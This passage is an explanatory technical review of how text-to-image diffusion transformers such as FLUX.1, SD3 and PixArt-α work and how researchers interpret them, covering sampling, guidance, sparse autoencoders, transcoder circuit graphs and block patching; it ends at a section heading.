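# Interpreting text-to-image diffusion transformers: internal representations, text conditioning and the starting noise

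## How a diffusion transformer turns noise and a prompt into an image

A text-to-image diffusion transformer is a neural network that generates images from written descriptions, called prompts. It starts from an array of random numbers and removes noise in a series of steps, using the prompt as an extra input at each step, until the array can be decoded into an image. The design combines diffusion models, which generate data by learning to undo the gradual addition of noise, with the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Early image diffusion models nearly all used a convolutional network called a U-Net. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, named the result a diffusion transformer (DiT), and found that image quality kept improving as they gave the network more computation. Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3)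 from Stability AI, FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs and Qwen-Image from Alibaba's Qwen team all descend from that design.

To learn how a diffusion transformer works, researchers record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, and look for patterns in them. To interpret those patterns correctly, they need to know the network's inputs at each step: a noisy image, a number giving the noise level, the prompt, and in some models a guidance setting.

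### Noise, latents and the sampling loop

Training starts from real images. The training code mixes each image with random Gaussian noise and asks the network to work out what it added. In the formulation that Peebles and Xie took over from earlier diffusion models, the mixture at step t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ is a preset constant that falls towards zero as t grows. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts ε. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

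SD3 and FLUX.1 use a variant called rectified flow, which joins image and noise by a straight line. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the SD3 paper, write it as

zₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

with t running from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network's target is now the velocity, ε − x₀, which is the direction in which zₜ moves as t increases. A useful identity follows. Since zₜ = x₀ + t(ε − x₀), subtracting t times the predicted velocity from the current zₜ gives the network's current estimate of the finished image, so an experimenter can decode a preview at any step. At t = 1 the mixture holds no trace of any image, and the best possible estimate is an average over the training data or, with a prompt, over the images that fit the prompt. An ideal network's first preview would be the same blur for every draw of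 noise.

Rectified-flow models are not diffusion models in the older sense. *ConceptAttention* (2025), an interpretability paper on FLUX and SD3, calls them diffusion models for convenience, as does most of the literature. The direction of time is more confusing, because some descriptions of FLUX put the noise at t = 0 and the image at t = 1.

A separate network, an autoencoder, first compresses the image into a smaller array called the latent. The transformer works only on latents, noisy or clean. In Peebles and Xie's experiments, a 256 × 256 colour image became a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers, or channels, at each position. Esser and colleagues found that sixteen channels gave much better reconstructions than four, and FLUX.1 also uses sixteen.

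A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, so its first layer cuts the latent into small square patches and maps each one linearly to a longer vector. The figures here for FLUX.1 come from *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial reconstruction from the public code, because Black Forest Labs never released technical documentation of the architecture. A 1024 × 1024 image corresponds to a 128 × 128 latent, which 2 × 2 patches divide into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 image tokens. Each token represents a square of 16 × 16 pixels, and the linear map turns its 64 numbers into a vector of 3,072. Positional codes give the attention layers each token's location on the grid.

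To generate an image, the sampler draws a latent of pure noise. A number called the seed initialises the random generator, so the same seed at the same resolution gives the same starting noise (software and hardware permitting). The sampler then repeats one small update,

zₜ₋Δ = zₜ − Δ · v(zₜ, t, c)

where c is the prompt, v is the network's velocity prediction and Δ is the step size. When t reaches 0, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels. The sample code that Black Forest Labs publishes for the FLUX.1 [dev] model uses 50 steps and sets the seed to 0.

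Only the latent carries over from one step to the next. The sampler computes the prompt's embeddings once and reuses them at every step. It discards the network's internal activations after each step, so they can affect later steps only through the latent.

The loop above adds no randomness after the starting noise is drawn. In *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022) make the same point about DDIM, an older deterministic sampler in which the starting noise determines the result. Other samplers, including the one Peebles and Xie used, add fresh noise after each step. With those samplers, using the same seed reproduces this later noise as well as the starting noise.

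Step 25 of 50 can mean quite different amounts of noise in two models, because their schedules can differ. At 1024 × 1024, Esser and colleagues shift the schedule so that the sampler spends more of its steps at high noise, replacing t with 3t / (1 + 2t). Halfway through the steps, t is then 0.75 instead of 0.5.

### Inside one block

The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, 28 in Peebles and Xie's largest model and 57 in FLUX.1. Each block adds to every token's vector twice. The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and the second comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token separately. Interpretability researchers call the running sum at each token the residual stream.

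Attention computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's output. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the dimension of the key vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned projections.

So far this is an ordinary transformer. What is particular to the DiT is the way the noise level gets in. A standard transformer normalises the vector before each layer and then applies a learned scale and shift that stay the same for every input. Peebles and Xie let the conditioning set those numbers, a scheme called adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN. *FRDiff* (2023) gives explicit equations, which for the attention half of a block come to

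h = γ(t) · LayerNorm(x) + β(t)

x ← x + α(t) · Attention(h)

and the MLP half has the same form. A small network computes the scale γ, the shift β and the gate α from an embedding of the timestep. In the variant that caught on, AdaLN-Zero, the gates start training at zero, so that each block at first passes its input through unchanged.

The gate α matters for interpretation because an attention layer can produce a large output that barely reaches the residual stream when α is close to zero at that timestep. The same weights also do somewhat different things at different noise levels, so a finding about "block 12" is incomplete without the timestep.

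Peebles and Xie's models took a class label such as "golden retriever" rather than a sentence. They added the label's embedding to the timestep embedding and fed the sum in through AdaLN. On that task, AdaLN-Zero beat the alternatives Peebles and Xie tried. After 400,000 training iterations, its FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, was nearly half that of a model that took the label as an extra token. But AdaLN applies the same function to every token, so it suits a class label much better than a sentence that puts a red cube on the left and a blue ball on the right.

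### Two ways of bringing in the prompt

A text encoder, a pretrained language model with frozen weights, first turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per text token. The image model must then pass information from these vectors to the image tokens.

*PIXART-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023), one of the early text-to-image diffusion transformers, adds a cross-attention layer to each block. The layer's queries come from the image tokens, and its keys and values come from the text encoder's output. *EC-DIT* (2024) does the same, placing the layer between self-attention and the MLP. Information flows only from text to image, so the text vectors are identical in every block, at every denoising step and for every seed.

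SD3 introduced joint attention, and a transformer built around it is called a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT). An MM-DiT puts text and image tokens into one sequence and runs a single attention operation over all of them, so each kind of token can draw on the other. Each kind keeps its own weights, so Esser and colleagues describe the design as equivalent to two transformers that join their sequences for attention. They trained several designs on the same captioned dataset, and the MM-DiT did clearly better than both a cross-attention DiT and a DiT that used a single set of weights for text and image.

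In PixArt-α, the text token vector for "dog" depends only on the prompt. In an MM-DiT such as FLUX, this is true only until the first joint attention. After that, the vector also depends on the noisy latent, and therefore on the seed and the timestep, so a pattern in FLUX's text tokens does not necessarily come from the text.

According to *ReFlex* (2025), an image-editing paper, FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks like those in SD3, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for text and image tokens. Greenberg adds that in a double-stream block the MLP works on what attention has just added, whereas in a single-stream block attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. Removing a block's attention therefore changes the input to that block's MLP only if the block is double-stream.

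Besides one vector per token, SD3 and FLUX.1 receive a single pooled vector for the whole prompt from a text encoder called CLIP, and they add it to the timestep embedding that drives AdaLN. Blocking attention from image tokens to text tokens would therefore still leave a coarse summary of the prompt acting on every image token through the scales, shifts and gates. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in FLUX, correctly describes the text and image streams as interacting only in joint attention, but the pooled vector is outside both streams. LongCat-Image otherwise follows FLUX.1 [dev] but omits the text from AdaLN because, according to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), it brought negligible gains.

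Qwen-Image is an MM-DiT with 60 double-stream layers and 20 billion parameters. Its text encoder is a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. The pipeline wraps every prompt in a template, given in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), that instructs the encoder to describe the image by its colours, quantities, shapes, spatial relationships and other features. All prompts therefore share a good deal of text that the user didn't type, and even an empty prompt would give the encoder an instruction to process. The successor model keeps the MM-DiT but uses a newer encoder, Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

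### Classifier-free guidance

A network trained as above follows prompts only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance (CFG), from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the code now and then replaces the prompt with a null input, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a description. At generation time the sampler runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt c (the conditional pass) and once with the null prompt ∅ (the unconditional pass), and combines the outputs:

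v_guided = v(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · (v(zₜ, t, c) − v(zₜ, t, ∅))

When s = 1, the result is the conditional prediction. When s is above 1, the result moves past it, further away from the unconditional prediction. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) times the conditional output minus w times the unconditional one, so their w is s − 1. The same "guidance scale" may therefore mean different amounts of guidance in different papers.

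For example, one number in the latent might be 0.50, with a predicted velocity of 0.9 from the unconditional pass and 1.2 from the conditional pass. The prompt therefore changes the prediction by 0.3. Guidance with s = 3.5 scales this difference to 1.05, so the guided velocity is 0.9 + 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.95. A step of size 0.02 then moves the latent value to 0.50 − 0.02 × 1.95 = 0.461, whereas the conditional prediction alone would have moved it to 0.476.

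The motivation comes from Bayes' rule, under which the difference between the two outputs approximates the direction that makes the noisy image easier to recognise as a picture of c. Ho and Salimans note that for real networks this difference is not generally the gradient of any classifier.

At each step, the conditional and unconditional passes receive the same latent zₜ, and the sampler merges their two predictions to update it. At the first step the latent is pure noise, so the unconditional pass works without any influence from the prompt. From the second step on, it works on a latent that the prompt has already changed. Midway through a run for "a cat on a sofa", the latent may contain a visible cat, and the unconditional pass will denoise that cat. An unconditional generation is different because the network runs from start to finish with the null prompt and produces some other picture.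 Comparisons between prompted and unprompted activations can take the unprompted activations from either an unconditional pass or an unconditional generation, and this choice greatly affects what a similarity between them shows.

Null prompts also differ from model to model. Peebles and Xie used a learned vector. In the training runs that compared formulations, Esser and colleagues set the output of each of their three text encoders to zero independently with a probability of 46.4%, so all three were zero in about a tenth of the training steps. In everyday use, people often encode an empty string instead, which gives a sequence of non-zero vectors.

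Running the network twice doubles the computation, and guidance distillation avoids this. Meng and colleagues trained a student network to reproduce, in one pass, the combined output that a teacher needed two passes to compute. The student takes the guidance strength as an input, much as it takes the timestep. Black Forest Labs describes FLUX.1 [dev] as a model of this type. The model embeds its guidance value (3.5 in the sample code) and adds the result to the timestep embedding and the pooled prompt vector. The sum is the input to AdaLN, so the guidance value no longer multiplies a difference between two predictions.

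So FLUX.1 [dev] normally runs no unconditional pass. An experimenter can still give it an empty prompt, but the model has no guidance calculation that would use the result. Black Forest Labs has not disclosed how it trained the model, so it is unclear how often training included empty prompts. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) applied ordinary two-pass guidance to FLUX.1 [dev] and attributes part of a modest shortfall in performance to the mismatch between that method and the model. The faster FLUX.1 [schnell] was distilled further, which cuts sampling to about four steps.

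### Looking inside

Most experiments on these networks use one of four basic tools. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the finished picture will contain a dog. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses "probe" more loosely, to mean measuring how far the activations of attention heads differ between the two passes of CFG, without a classifier. Ablation means removing a component, by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and seeing how the image changes.

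Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. ReFlex records intermediate features while the model generates a source image and injects them while it generates a target image, to identify which features carry over the source's structure. Steering adds a vector to the activations during generation to push the image towards or away from some attribute. *SHIFT* (2026) does this in FLUX.1, mainly in the double-stream blocks, where text and image are still separate. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders rewrite activations as combinations of many simpler features, which researchers can then ablate, patch or steer individually.

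With a deterministic sampler and fixed settings, the activation at a given block, token and step depends only on the network (its architecture and trained weights), the prompt and the starting noise. A regularity in a diffusion transformer's activations could therefore come from any of the three. Suppose a researcher runs a thousand prompts and finds an attention head that concentrates on the same corner of the image every time. The weights may make it do so for any input, or the prompts may all have come from one template. The researcher may also have left the seed at 0, as in the sample code, so that every run began from the same noise, with the same chance irregularity in that corner. The recorded activations look alike in all three cases, so the researcher still has to work out which one produced the pattern.

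## The case that the network holds interpretable features and circuits

Many interpretability researchers would look for the source of such a pattern in the network. They think training leaves many reusable features in the weights. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for something a person can recognise, such as a dog, the colour red or a reflection in water. The prompt and the starting noise determine which features become active in a particular run, but the set of available features stays the same. Researchers can therefore find the features, name them, and turn them up or down to change the picture. A more ambitious version of this view adds circuits, which are paths through which features in early layers activate or suppress features in later ones.

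The approach comes from work on language models, where single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and only a few features are active at once. If this is right, researchers have to recover the directions from recorded activations rather than study single neurons.

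### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. In the version that Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied to image generation, an encoder computes the weights s and a decoder adds up the features:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act))

ĥ = W_dec · s + b_pre

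The columns of W_dec are the feature vectors. TopK sets all but the k largest weights to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ, plus a term that revives "dead" features, ones that have stopped activating. This loss does not measure whether the features are interpretable, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

With a language model, the main choice is which layer to study, but a diffusion model also has denoising steps and image positions. Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a U-Net with transformer blocks. They chose the four of its eleven text-conditioned blocks whose removal changed the images most, and decomposed the update that each block adds to the residual stream. They used one SAE per block for all 256 positions of a 16 × 16 grid, so a feature has the same vector wherever it activates in the image. They studied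 only one-step generation, in which the network turns pure noise into a finished image in a single pass. A model distilled to do this has to lay out the whole image at once, whereas an ordinary model's first pass produces little more than a blur.

Surkov and colleagues collected 384 million activation vectors per block from 1.5 million prompts. With 5,120 features, ten of them active at a time, the SAEs recovered between 59% and 74% of the variance in the four blocks. To test whether each feature had a consistent meaning, they took ten images from among those that activated it most and measured their similarity with CLIP. The average similarity was 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the block, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for single neurons, 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images made from the same prompt. On this measure, SAE features are only modestly more specific than neurons. They also miss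 some cases. GPT-4o wrote captions for the features of one block, and when the researchers generated images from prompts that closely matched a caption, the feature activated in 60% of them, against 6% for a random baseline. Some of the misses may be due to the captions.

Surkov and colleagues define a feature's "top example" as a prompt together with its starting noise. Their main causal test, a benchmark called RIEBench, compares two runs that start from the same noise with nearly identical prompts, such as one about a pig and one about a bunny. They add the pig's most distinctive features to the bunny run, subtract the bunny's, and measure how well the result fits the pig prompt and how much the image has changed overall. In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features gave a better fit for a given amount of change than either neurons or a direct transfer of the whole activation. The exception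 was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The direct transfer was also highly effective, so much of the ability to edit comes from the activations, and the SAE mainly adds finer control. Each example uses a single seed, so the benchmark does not measure how often the same edit would work from other starting noise.

The features also carry over to conditions the SAEs never saw in training, which is better evidence that they belong to the network. The SAEs reconstruct activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the ordinary SDXL model that Turbo is derived from, and adding a feature changes the images there too. In SDXL, classifier-free guidance complicates the procedure. When Surkov and colleagues added a "tiger texture" feature to both the conditional and the unconditional pass, no stripes appeared, even at double strength, because guidance amplifies the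 difference between the two passes and an addition common to both largely cancels out. Adding the feature to the conditional pass and subtracting it from the unconditional one worked best.

They also trained an SAE on layer 18 of FLUX.1 [schnell], the last double-stream block, counting from 0. Adding its features changed the images generated by four-step [schnell] and by FLUX.1 [dev]. But to get good results, they had to add the feature after every layer from 18 onwards, a much stronger intervention than adding it only at layer 18. The only evidence they give for FLUX is example images, without measurements.

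### Dictionaries for diffusion transformers

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, studied FLUX.1 [schnell] in more depth. They trained SAEs on the residual stream itself, again mostly at layer 18 and only on the pure-noise step. More than 99% of the features in their first SAEs were dead, yet these SAEs could still explain over 60% of the variance, because most of the variance in FLUX's residual stream lies along a few dozen directions that a handful of features can cover. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features. To fix this, they whitened the data before training. They rotated it onto its principal components, subtracted the mean and divided each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction counted equally. This reduced the share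 of dead features to below 30%.

Shabalin and colleagues compared SAEs with inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), a method that needs less compute. ITDA has no trained encoder, and its dictionary consists of activation vectors taken from the data. It approximates each new activation from the existing entries, using a search procedure called gradient pursuit, and adds the activation to the dictionary if the error exceeds a threshold. Every entry can therefore be traced to one token in one run, but it also contains whatever was peculiar to that run, including its noise.

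To score thousands of features without human labellers, Shabalin and colleagues used the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model received images with a feature's active areas painted blue and wrote one description for them all. It then judged, one image at a time, whether further images fitted that description. SAE and ITDA features scored about equally and generally above MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. ITDA also reconstructed activations better than SAEs at similar dictionary sizes. Inspection by eye gave a different ranking, because ITDA features mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while SAE features captured objects such as hats and faces. The automatic score did not reflect this difference, since a feature that responds to "blue areas" can score as well as one that responds to hats.

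Steering worked, but only within limits. An anime-style feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no such effect for "A person". Steering at every step caused visible artefacts, so the published examples use it in only the first five of seven steps. Subtracting a feature removed only small details. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already built a related image.

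A dictionary trained only on pure noise may be a poor fit for later steps, when the latent contains a recognisable picture. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, therefore gave the SAE the timestep. Before encoding an activation x, their network rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on t:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

They trained one such SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, with up to 73,728 features per layer. On 500 held-out image–caption pairs, the timestep input raised the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the tokens, without the timestep input, raised it to 0.962, and the two changes together raised it to 0.964. Most of the gain in similarity therefore came from the sampling, although the timestep input also reduced the squared error on held-out data by about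 a fifth.

Huang and colleagues conclude that diffusion transformers learn a hierarchy of concepts during pretraining. They report features for depth ("near", "far", "shadow"), for classes such as eagles and Rococo buildings, and for parts such as beaks and windows. To find these features, they gathered 1,000 images of each target, averaged the activations and looked for the image tokens that matched best. This procedure can confirm that a concept is present, but because it starts from the concept, it reveals little about the rest of the dictionary. With a sparsity setting of 5%, some 3,700 features may be active at one token, too many to read one by one.

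The activations came from real photographs with noise added, so the features describe how PixArt-α processes such images, which may differ from how it builds a picture out of noise. The loss also penalises differences between neighbouring timesteps (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025, preprint version), so features that persist smoothly from step to step are partly a product of the training method.

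### From features to circuits

An SAE decomposes activations at one point in the network. It does not show how a feature in one block leads to a feature in a later block, because an MLP lies between them and its effect on any one feature depends on the rest of its input. *DifFRACT* gets round this with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input through a wide layer of sparse features. For an input x at timestep t, the transcoder computes

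z = ReLU(W_enc · x_mod + b_enc)

TC(x, t) = W_dec · z + b_dec

where x_mod includes the same kind of timestep adjustment as in Huang and colleagues' SAE. The loss is

L = E‖MLP(x) − TC(x, t)‖² / Σⱼ Var(MLP(x)ⱼ) + λ · E‖z‖₁

The first term is the prediction error divided by the total variance of the MLP's output. This division keeps blocks with large outputs from dominating, since typical output sizes in FLUX differ by a factor of 13 between blocks, streams and steps. The second term penalises the sum of the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

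The team trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first sixteen double-stream blocks of FLUX.1 [schnell], with 49,152 features apiece. In a separate comparison at three blocks, transcoders did as well as SAEs or slightly better. The timestep input made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, leaving it out roughly doubled the error at one block, and another block needed several times as many active features to reach the same error. The image-stream result fits Huang and colleagues' modest gain, since PixArt-α's residual stream contains only image tokens.

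The transcoders have a relative error of 4% to 30% in the image stream and about 1% or less in the text stream. The low text error may overstate their accuracy, because FLUX pads every prompt to 512 tokens and most of the text activations come from padding. Replacing all 32 MLPs at once produced final latents with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The images kept their composition and style but lost or changed fine detail.

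To trace a circuit, the researcher picks one target feature at one position, for one prompt, one seed and one denoising step. A single run of the network supplies everything needed for a "local replacement model", in which three kinds of component change:

- Each layer normalisation keeps the divisor it had in that run.
- Each attention layer keeps the attention probabilities it had in that run.
- Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus the recorded error, so that nothing is lost on this input.

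For that one input, the replacement gives the same output as the original network, apart from rounding. With those parts frozen and the set of active features held fixed, everything left is linear. The target's value before its ReLU, h*, then splits exactly into contributions:

h* − b = sum of all contributions A

A(feature) = z · ⟨α ⊙ g, d⟩

A(error) = ⟨α ⊙ ε, g⟩

A(input) = ⟨r, g₀⟩

Here b collects the constant terms, z is the source feature's activation and d its decoder vector, and α is the AdaLN gate that scales the MLP's output. The gradient g measures how much h* would change if the residual stream just after the source block changed, and g₀ is the same gradient at the entry to the first block. The transcoder's error is ε and the input embedding is r. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product.

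For example, a "red" text feature with an activation of 2.0 and a dot product of 1.5 contributes 3.0 to the target, found by multiplying the two. A "white" feature with an activation of 4.0 and a dot product of −0.5 contributes −2.0, which lowers the target's value.

Each source has its own sources, and tracing them all would take far too long, so the algorithm expands the 50 most influential features at a time, up to 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. The algorithm then merges the copies of each feature at different positions and prunes the graph, keeping the vertices that carry 80% of the influence in each stream and the edges that carry 98% of what remains. For a typical image feature, this reduces the graph from about 10,000 vertices to about 310. Merging positions can hide cancellations, for instance when a feature has a positive effect on the target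 in one corner of the image and a negative effect in another.

In such a graph, other features supply 84% of the target value, h* − b, when the target is a text feature. When it is an image feature, other features supply 46%, error terms 30% and the input embeddings 12%, and the remainder falls below the thresholds or is lost in pruning. Named features therefore leave about half of an image feature's value unexplained. The team also removed individual features from the original network and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for image-feature graphs and 0.55 for text-feature graphs, so the graphs predict the order of effects fairly well, with a good deal of scatter among the weaker effects.

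### Separate inputs for the latent and the prompt

The graphs in *DifFRACT* have separate input vertices for the patches of the noisy latent and for the prompt tokens. Each graph therefore shows how much influence reaches the target directly from the latent and how much from the prompt, which makes the graphs unusually relevant to whether a pattern comes from the noise or the prompt. Each feature also belongs to either the text stream or the image stream, so the team could add up the influence from each stream.

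They did so for 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature at each of the four steps of FLUX.1 [schnell], and later at matching noise levels in two other models. The average share of the influence that came from the image stream was as follows:

| Noise level t | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| about 0.75 | 71.4% | 80.4% | 31.0% |
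| about 0.5 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| about 0.25 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |

In [schnell], edges that cross between the streams also fell from 14.9% of the total to 2.0%. The team describes this as a shift from prompt-driven to image-driven computation, and an intervention supports this. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none of 36.

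The image-driven share does not come only from the starting noise, because from the second step on it includes anything the prompt has already put into the latent, such as a cat. The text share, in turn, includes information from the latent, which the text tokens also carry. The count leaves out two other routes. The graph treats AdaLN's outputs as constants, so the influence of the pooled CLIP vector never appears as text. It also freezes the attention probabilities, so if the starting noise determines where a token attends, the graph shows what information the token receives but not why it attends there.

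### Interventions under blind labelling

In ten experiments, *DifFRACT* compared pairs of images generated from the same seed, one with an intervention and one without. Annotators answered one fixed question about each pair without knowing which intervention had produced it. Five of the experiments had three annotators and five had one.

The most thorough experiment concerned objects that FLUX tends to paint red whatever the prompt asks for, such as a white stop sign or a black ladybird. The graph for a "red" image feature traced the problem to text features on the object's name, which pushed towards red more strongly than the word "white" pushed against it. The team suppressed the red feature together with three companions, and varied only how they chose the companions, over 8 prompts and 30 seeds:

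| How the companions were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| most active on the prompt's tokens | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph clearly beat the single feature, but its lead over co-activation, a much simpler rule that needs no circuit tracing, was not statistically significant for colour. The graph's remaining advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, but this gap shrank from 7.9 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 2.5 when a vision-language model relabelled the images.

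Graphs can also reveal features that a search by activation would miss. For "a baseball bat on a table", the graph included features that respond to words such as "batter" and "glove", which are not in the prompt. Annotators judged that suppressing these features left a plain wooden stick in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% when the features for the bat itself were suppressed. The vision-language model put the first figure at 37.5%, because it often labelled as a bat what the annotators labelled as a stick. The effect has the same direction in both sets of judgments, but its size differs greatly.

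Another graph contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. Inverting this feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 1 of 36 images. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images, but the combined run used different strengths from the single ones, so the increase may not be due only to combining the two interventions.

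The strength of the intervention matters in all of these experiments. To suppress the red feature, the team multiplied its activation by −80, which in effect adds a very large vector in the opposite direction to the residual stream. This shows that the direction can control the image, but not how much the network relies on the feature at its normal level. One control makes it less likely that strength alone explains the effects in general. Two features that ranked low in a graph for reflections left all 85 images unchanged at a strength of −30, while the top-ranked feature at the same strength weakened or removed the reflection in about half. But in a test of left and right placement, a strength of 30 ruined 59 of 80 images.

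Some features have a clear meaning but little of the effect that meaning suggests. FLUX has text features that respond to "without" and "empty", but amplifying them for prompts like "a room without a cat" removed the cat in only 12.5% of images, compared with 8.75% with no intervention. Amplifying the features for "five" in prompts that asked for five objects raised the average count from 5.31 to 6.44, further from the target. So a label based on what activates a feature doesn't reliably describe what the feature does.

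The examples also come from an exploratory search. The team inspected about 2,000 of some 1.6 million features in the 32 dictionaries and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded, so they did not select only the successes. Even so, the successes are weak evidence of how interpretable a typical feature is. Each graph also describes a single seed, so a finding from it must be tested on other seeds to show that it generalises. In one experiment, the graph for a blue cup beside a red apple contained stray "red" features that could turn the cup red when amplified. In two of the five seeds shown, however, these features were absent from the graph, and amplifying them coloured the background instead.

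A larger gap is that the graphs cover only 16 of the 57 blocks in FLUX.1. Every intervention passes through the other 41, including all 38 single-stream blocks, before it reaches the image. The circuits show how a "red" feature arises in the middle of the network, but not how the later blocks turn it into red pixels.

The results replicated well in FLUX.1 [dev], a close relative of the original model, and less well in the more distant SD3.5-medium. In FLUX.1 [dev], companions chosen using the graph produced the requested colour in 81.9% of the images that had come out red, compared with 62.7% for those chosen by co-activation, and destroyed 7.2% of objects, compared with 31.3%. In SD3.5-medium, the colour figures were 65.7% and 41.4%, and even the companions chosen using the graph destroyed a third of the objects. A vision-language model did all the labelling for both models. The shift towards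 the image stream was also only about half complete in SD3.5-medium, where direct input from the text embeddings still supplied 17.2% of the influence late in the run, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models.

The method may explain part of this weakness. The team reused the sparsity penalty it had tuned for FLUX, and the transcoders for SD3.5-medium had up to 2,986 active features per image token. Each model also needed its own dictionary and a new choice of features, so the replications concern a general pattern of organisation and do not show whether two networks share any particular feature.

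## The case that particular blocks and heads have fixed roles

Researchers have to train a new feature dictionary for every model. A coarser approach, which needs no dictionary, is to identify which parts of the network do which job. Its proponents hold that particular blocks and heads have particular functions. For instance, a few blocks might read a celebrity's name from the prompt, while one attention head controls which object goes on the left. If a block or head keeps its role regardless of the prompt and starting noise, a regularity found there is a property of the network. Researchers usually test this by changing one block or head, holding the rest of the run constant and seeing what happens to the image.

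### Where a name enters the image

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks responsible for a given piece of knowledge, such as what Batman looks like. They score each block by how much the relevant words add to the image tokens there. For image token i and text token j, the score is

C(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ aₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) · Oₕ ‖

where aₕ(i, j) is the attention weight between the two tokens in head h, vₕ(j) is the text token's value vector and Oₕ is the head's output projection. A word that receives a lot of attention but has a tiny value vector therefore scores low. Zarei and colleagues average the score over image tokens, prompts and seeds, then rank the blocks.

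To check the ranking, they built a dataset of paired prompts covering artistic styles, copyrighted characters, celebrities, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. For example, "the Batman walking through a desert" is paired with the neutral prompt "a character walking through a desert". The model generates an image from the Batman prompt, except that the top-ranked blocks receive the neutral text. In PixArt-α, this only requires swapping the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, the text tokens change from block to block, so the researchers run the model with both prompts and copy the neutral run's text tokens into the chosen blocks of the Batman run. Nothing else is changed, including the text that the remaining blocks receive. They then use a vision-language model to check whether Batman is in the image, and a separate similarity measure to assess artistic style.

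Patching a few blocks often had a large effect. In PixArt-α, patching four of the 28 blocks reduced the number of artists whose styles were recognisable from 156 to 32. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks to remove and Van Gogh's about twelve. In FLUX, patching two of 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals were harder to remove. The knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA, a DiT that uses a small language model as its text encoder, and was more spread out in PixArt-α.

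Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a brute-force search, in which they patched every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α and kept the most effective one. That run lowered the style score from 0.848 to 0.767, whereas the six top-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778. The ranking came close with about a twenty-eighth of the computation, but the search did better even though it considered only consecutive blocks. The blocks where a word adds most are therefore not exactly the ones where patching has the most effect. Another reason for a mismatch in FLUX is that the ranking score, as written, omits the AdaLN gate.

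The experiment shows where the name enters the image, but not where the associated knowledge is stored. Removing "Batman" from a block's text input stops that block from passing the name on, but the cape and mask may still depend on weights in later MLPs, which respond to the block's output, or on associations already present in the text encoder's output. In FLUX, the patch also changes only the text tokens, not the pooled CLIP vector.

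### Removing, silencing and doubling text in MM-DiTs

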